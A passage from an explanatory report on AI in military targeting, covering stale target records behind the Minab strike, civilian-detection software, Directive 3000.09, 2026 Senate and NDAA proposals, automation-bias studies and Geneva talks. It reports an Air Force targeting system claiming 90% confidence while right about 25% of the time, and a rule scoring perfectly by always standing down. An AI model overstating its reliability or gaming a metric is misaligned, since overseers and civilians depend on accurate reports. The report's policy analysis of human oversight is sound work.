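0.26 × 0.10 / (0.26 × 0.10 + 0.74 × 0.95) ≈ 3.6%

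which is within the 5% limit. If the image does show them, the chance rises to about 86%. For 100 old entries, this check would cut the number of mistaken attacks from 26 to fewer than three and hold up about four lawful ones. A second look would help further only if it could catch what the first one missed. Another analyst with the same photograph might make the same mistake.

The drawback of checking is mostly the time it takes. If 400 of 1,000 targets need checking and each check takes half an hour, 20 analysts would need ten hours. That would be a long delay on the first day of a war, but a fixed installation will still be there ten hours later. Moving targets are the most likely to be lost through delay, but records of their positions are usually recent because older ones are useless. Analysts can also check most of a list before any war begins. If time is short, they should start with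 the buildings where the most people might be inside.

The reports about Minab suggest that a warning is too weak a response to an expired record, since warnings existed and commanders reportedly bypassed them. If 400 of 1,000 targets carry the same warning, it also does not help a hurried officer choose which to check first. A stronger design would make an expired entry fail a hard rule until someone confirms the building's use, and would record the name of anyone who overrides the rule.

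### AI that looks for civilians

The Minab strike can also be used to argue for more AI. In 2022 Larry Lewis, whose later review of civilian harm cases is described above, and Andrew Ilachinski, both of CNA, a nonprofit research organization that advises the US military, proposed software to protect civilians. It would detect people entering a target area, notice changes since the casualty estimate, and warn that the object under attack may not be the one analysts identified. It could also recognize protective symbols such as the red cross.

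Their case relies largely on how past mistakes happened. Software might have spotted the late arrivals in Khan's records, or passed on facts that somebody already knew, such as the changes the analyst noted in 2019. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, or an internet search, could have prevented the Minab strike. His argument is convincing for a school that appeared in Iranian business listings, but less so for a clinic that opened in a basement a week before a strike.

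These cases show a need for such tools, but there is much less evidence that the tools work in war. According to Air Force Times, an experimental Air Force targeting system was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, while reporting 90% confidence. A planner that relied on the 90% figure would make the tiger planner's error on a larger scale.

Protective software can tolerate more errors than targeting software if it can stop attacks but not approve them. A false alarm then leads to a second look. If it misses a school, the civilians there are no worse off than they would be without the software, unless reviewers have begun to rely on it.

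### How speed can use up the gain

Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian sites and human reviewers catch half of them, leaving 25 mistaken attacks. A detector that catches 60% of the civilian sites, independently of the reviewers, would cut this to ten. But commanders might use the time they save to attack twice as many targets, and reviewers with less time for each might catch only 20% of the civilian sites the detector misses. If the same share of proposed targets were civilian, this would lead to 32 mistaken attacks.

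| | Targets | Civilian sites | Detector catches | Reviewers catch | Mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1,000 | 50 | – | 50% | 25 |
| Detector, same pace | 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Detector, double pace | 2,000 | 100 | 60% | 20% | 32 |

When the pace doubles, mistakes fall from 2.5% to 1.6% of proposed targets, but the number of mistaken attacks rises from 25 to 32. A force that tracked only the error rate would report an improvement. A faster campaign might end sooner and need fewer strikes later, but this would have to be shown for a particular war.

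Several people with experience of these systems expect human reviewers to perform worse under pressure. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti of a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

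The pace of the first day only partly explains the Minab strike. The school had been visible in satellite images for years, and analysts could have corrected the entry at any point in that time. Haste mattered in the last days of February. According to Erfan, an order for an extensive assault then left staff much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Software that rechecked the whole list every month in peacetime would avoid most of the conflict between speed and care. But it would also regularly flag entries for people to investigate, and the staff cuts had left few people for that work.

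## What governments require before an autonomous weapon is used

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons. It probably did not cover Maven during the war with Iran, because Maven does not fire anything itself. The directive lists what officials must confirm before anyone builds or uses a weapon that chooses its own targets. In 2026 several US senators proposed stricter tests, and governments meeting in Geneva are still arguing over an international rule.

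### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version bans no type of weapon. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who explains that human judgment does not mean manual control, and that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

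A weapon must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It has to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for instructions. Engineers could treat this requirement as a hard rule and verify it much as they verify a keep-out area, but they can't verify "appropriate" judgment that way because the directive never defines the word.

The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The policy chief and the vice chairman must approve it again before fielding, this time with the acquisition chief. In the first review, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets". In the second, they check that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, its use and the data it receives. Monitoring the data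 might have caught a record like Minab's, which became wrong while the software stayed the same.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Under it, officials should reduce failures to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so somebody still has to decide what is acceptable. Under the directive, this doesn't mean never engaging a target, so a weapon can't meet the standard just by always standing down, which is how one rule got a perfect record in the experiment by Bagci and colleagues.

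The directive focuses mainly on failures called "unintended engagements", which include civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a commander lawfully accepts ten civilian deaths and the weapon causes ten, those deaths don't count as a failure.

### Retesting after changes

Any change to a weapon after its first operational tests requires further testing to confirm that safety features still work. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval, and someone has to judge whether they have. In Chupilkin's experiment, an edit as seemingly small as one new sentence in a language model's instructions could change which factor mattered most.

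The directive also requires proof that a weapon's software can be reprogrammed quickly, so that engineers can correct bad behavior. Each correction then needs its own tests. If a weapon receives an update every week and a full set of trials takes a month, its operators must use either an old version or one that has been only partly tested.

Suppliers could also change a system after testing. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, directs departments to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, modify an AI system that troops depend on. This should help keep the fielded version the same as the tested one.

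### Who is exempt

Four groups of weapons need no senior review, though they still need testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects
- supervised systems that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction
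- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

The second group probably includes missile defenses such as Patriot. The exemption makes sense when a missile is seconds away, but the Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in 2003 were also meant to shoot only at missiles.

The first exemption depends on how people intend to use the weapon. Tan notes that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous by policy alone. A software setting or an order could therefore determine whether a weapon needs review. But the directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exemption without approval.

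The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need." Since the 2026 defense authorization act, the Pentagon has had to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it does not have to report again if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

The directive leaves out cyber weapons, mines and anything that isn't a weapon system. Software that only recommends targets therefore seems to fall outside it, even though its mistakes can kill just as many people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. The directive covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention, while one bill before the U.S. Congress covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them.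 Read literally, the bill would include an ordinary homing missile, because once a person has chosen the target, the missile engages it without further help.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, until September 3, to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised version by early December, so this section describes the 2023 version. A law requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change, but does not require it to publish the change.

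In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected that the 90-day deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had properly analyzed the risks to US troops, including from friendly fire. Pete Hegseth had taken the opposite view in his AI strategy of January 2026, which stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Demand for such weapons is growing. Under a Pentagon memo of November 30, a new Autonomous Warfare Command is to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly. Meanwhile, the administration asked Congress to cut the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). That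 cut would leave the office with far fewer people to test a growing number of weapons.

### What the Senate bills would have a test show

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills from 2026. Four of them say something about what tests of a weapon or its software should cover:

| Sponsor | What the test or review should show | When it applies |
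|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Error rates no higher than those of trained operators | When the defense secretary waives a ban on lethal weapons without appropriate human judgment |
| Schiff | Performance in realistic settings with civilians present, including how people and machines work together | Before use, however the Pentagon buys the system |
| Coons and Reed | Certification and assurance throughout the system's life | Autonomous weapons that use AI, with some exemptions |
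| Gillibrand | Reliability in expected conditions, with known limits and assumptions written down | Before use of any high-consequence AI, including software that recommends targets |

Slotkin's test is the only one with a performance standard that a system could clearly fail, but it is also the narrowest, since it applies only to exceptions to a ban. Schiff's bill comes closest to testing for civilian harm, but it sets no limit on how much harm is acceptable in those trials. A weapon could kill a third of the simulated civilians in a crowded mock town and still complete the required test, though officials would presumably refuse to approve it.

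Coons and Reed rely more on the process. They would also exempt some weapons that the defense secretary judges "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, if a person supervises them continuously and Congress doesn't object. This comparison also has no stated measure.

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, has the widest reach because it covers decision-support systems used for lethal targeting. It would require a senior official to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system and recorded its assumptions. An assumption such as "target records are no more than a year old" would then at least be written down, so someone could check it.

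### Provisions in the 2027 defense authorization bill

These ideas can become law through the annual defense authorization act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. Liang reports that the section on autonomous weapons largely follows Coons and Reed and takes substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. The section would write the directive's review process into law, require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon, and create a database of failures and near misses.

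The draft bans lethal autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human judgment, as Slotkin proposed, but drops the waiver, along with the comparison with human error rates that was a condition of it. This makes the ban stricter, but what it prohibits depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. According to Just Security's description of the draft, reviewers would consider the risk to "nontargets" and the tests would take place in realistic surroundings. The description doesn't mention Schiff's requirement for civilians in the trials.

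The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this version would also extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls a "big change". A planning system that suggests which targets to attack could then need testing and human-control measures even if it never controlled a weapon.

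None of this was law by early December. The House and Senate each released a new version of the bill on December 8, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that they had not settled all their differences. The provisions from the summer could still change or be removed before the president signs the bill.

### What "no worse than a human" leaves out

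Slotkin's standard is attractive because it avoids having to decide how many errors are acceptable in absolute terms. ACAS X's designers took the same approach, requiring it to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. But such a comparison works only if testers agree on what counts as an error.

Suppose operators and a machine each classify 1,000 objects, of which 100 are military and 900 civilian:

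| | Military objects missed | Civilian objects attacked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained operators | 20 | 9 | 29 (2.9%) |
| Machine | 5 | 18 | 23 (2.3%) |

The machine has a lower overall error rate but attacks twice as many civilian objects, so it would pass a test that counted all errors equally and fail one that compared each type separately. Testers would also have to decide whether it is an error to attack the right target but kill too many people nearby, or to fail to ask for help.

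Testers also have to measure the human error rate, and small trials give imprecise estimates. If operators make two mistakes in 200 decisions, the estimate is 1%, but their true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. A machine with a 3% error rate would be within that range. Testers would need roughly 1,800 decisions each from the machine and the operators to have an 80% chance of detecting that the machine's rate is 2% when the operators' is 1%.

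Records from real wars can't easily replace such a trial. Officially, 0.6% of strikes in Iraq killed civilians, but Khan and Gopal's ground survey found that about one in five did. If the official figure were the human baseline, a weapon that killed civilians in 1% of its strikes would fail, whereas under the survey's figure, a weapon that killed civilians in one of every six strikes would pass. Undercounting past deaths would therefore make the standard stricter, which gives a force that wants autonomous weapons a reason to count them properly.

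Machines can also fail differently from people. If 1,000 operators each misjudge 1% of cases, their mistakes fall partly on different cases, whereas 1,000 weapons running the same software may all misjudge the same kind of building on the same day. An average error rate doesn't show this, so the comparison should hold in each kind of situation.

### DARPA's ASIMOV program

A fair comparison also requires trials of similar difficulty. Suppose operators misjudge 1% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones, while a machine misjudges 2% and 15%. The machine is worse at both. But if the operators' trial is half easy cases and the machine's is nine tenths easy cases, the machine will have the lower overall error rate, 3.3% compared with 5.5%.

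DARPA, which also ran the triage program In the Moment, started ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) in 2024. The program is meant to score how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Its seven contractors develop simulated environments for the program, not weapons. Testers can use these environments to vary a scenario step by step and see where a system fails. One contractor, CoVar, proposed to represent each scenario and the commander's intent as a graph of linked facts, from which software would calculate the ethical risk.

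A tester might begin with a tank in open country, then add a road, then a bus on the road, then a doubtful report about who is in the bus. If the system performs acceptably until the doubtful report is added, commanders learn where to stop relying on it, which would be more useful than a single pass mark.

DARPA's announcements describe the program's aims and name its contractors, but they include no scores for any system. The main obstacle is probably the difficulty scale. A case can be hard because the facts are unclear, or because people who agree on the facts disagree about what to do. A difficulty score can record that military lawyers disagree about whether 15 deaths are excessive, but it can't be used to decide which lawyers a weapon should follow.

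### Human approval as a safeguard

Most of these rules rely on a person to catch what the software misses, because nobody can write every relevant consideration into an objective. That person helps only if they are willing to reject a bad recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, makes people less likely to do so.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's opinion affects people's decisions about whether to kill. One colleague, Alan Wagner, had worked with Arkin on the ethical governor. Participants pretended to control an armed drone. They saw eight aerial pictures for less than a second each, all marked with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian ally. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say from memory whether it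 showed an enemy or an ally. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire.

The researchers told participants that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong. Its advice was random, yet when the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answers about two thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% on their final answers, no better than chance.

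The task was deliberately hard, and the participants weren't trained officers. Someone who has barely seen a picture may reasonably welcome a second opinion, but real approvals often involve similar uncertainty because images are blurred and reports are incomplete. More worryingly, most participants gave up their own judgment even though they had recorded it before seeing the machine's, a safeguard often suggested for officers. It would probably be safer to send every disagreement to a second person who does not know which answer came from the machine.

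Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with help from a person or an algorithm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they report that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore lead officers to trust AI more without improving their judgment.

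Suppose a planner makes 30 mistaken recommendations, and an officer working alone would object to 15 of them. If the officer drops two thirds of those objections after seeing the planner's answer, five remain, and the approval rule stops only one mistake in six. The Pentagon could measure the actual rate by planting known mistakes in exercises and counting how many of them officers reject. A bill by Senators Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the people who work with it, which might produce such numbers.

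### Time for each decision

Just Security reports that a Pentagon official declared, in the lawsuit over xAI, that the company's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is an average of one target every 173 seconds, and the rate on the first day of the war was twice as high.

These intervals do not show how long anyone spent on a decision, because several officers can work at once. With ten on duty at all times, they could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a day. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours of work, or 21 officers on duty at all times. When the same force handled a tenth as many targets, about two would have been enough. If software finds targets ten times faster, the force needs ten times as many reviewers to keep the same standard.

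More time would help only if officers could use it to check the recommendation against independent evidence. An officer with half an hour and access only to the faulty database would still have seen a naval base at Minab. The Senate bills mostly ignore this problem. Just Security notes that none addresses the speed and scale of attacks, and that they barely cover AI's role in building a target list before anyone approves a strike. A rule could set a minimum review time and a minimum number of independent sources for each target. Compliance would be easy to verify, but commanders would object to the delay.

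### The November 2026 talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. At a conference in November 2026 they agreed to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether it would be a binding treaty or a political commitment. Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with possible limits on a weapon's targets, area and time of operation. Developers could code limits on area and time directly as hard rules, but the requirement for human judgement and control is as difficult to test as the wording of Directive 3000.09.

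The United States has long held that existing law governs autonomous weapons and that states should share good practices instead of negotiating new prohibitions. It uses the term human "judgment" rather than "control" because it wants to allow weapons that choose targets after a person has decided to deploy them.

Russia also considers existing law sufficient and sees no case for a treaty or a moratorium. It accepts that people should keep control of such weapons but insists that each state decide how. Both countries voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 states supported.

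More than 120 states, including Austria and Costa Rica, want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Many want it to ban weapons that nobody can use in line with the laws of war and to regulate the rest. They argue that general rules written for human commanders leave too much unclear when software selects the target.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to require meaningful human control over the use of force and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that national policies can't be relied on. The main evidence is that in February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons. The ICRC likewise wants people to make the legal judgments.

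The convention works by consensus, so either the United States or Russia can block a binding text. The states that want a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997. That would probably be faster, but neither the United States nor Russia joined the landmine treaty.
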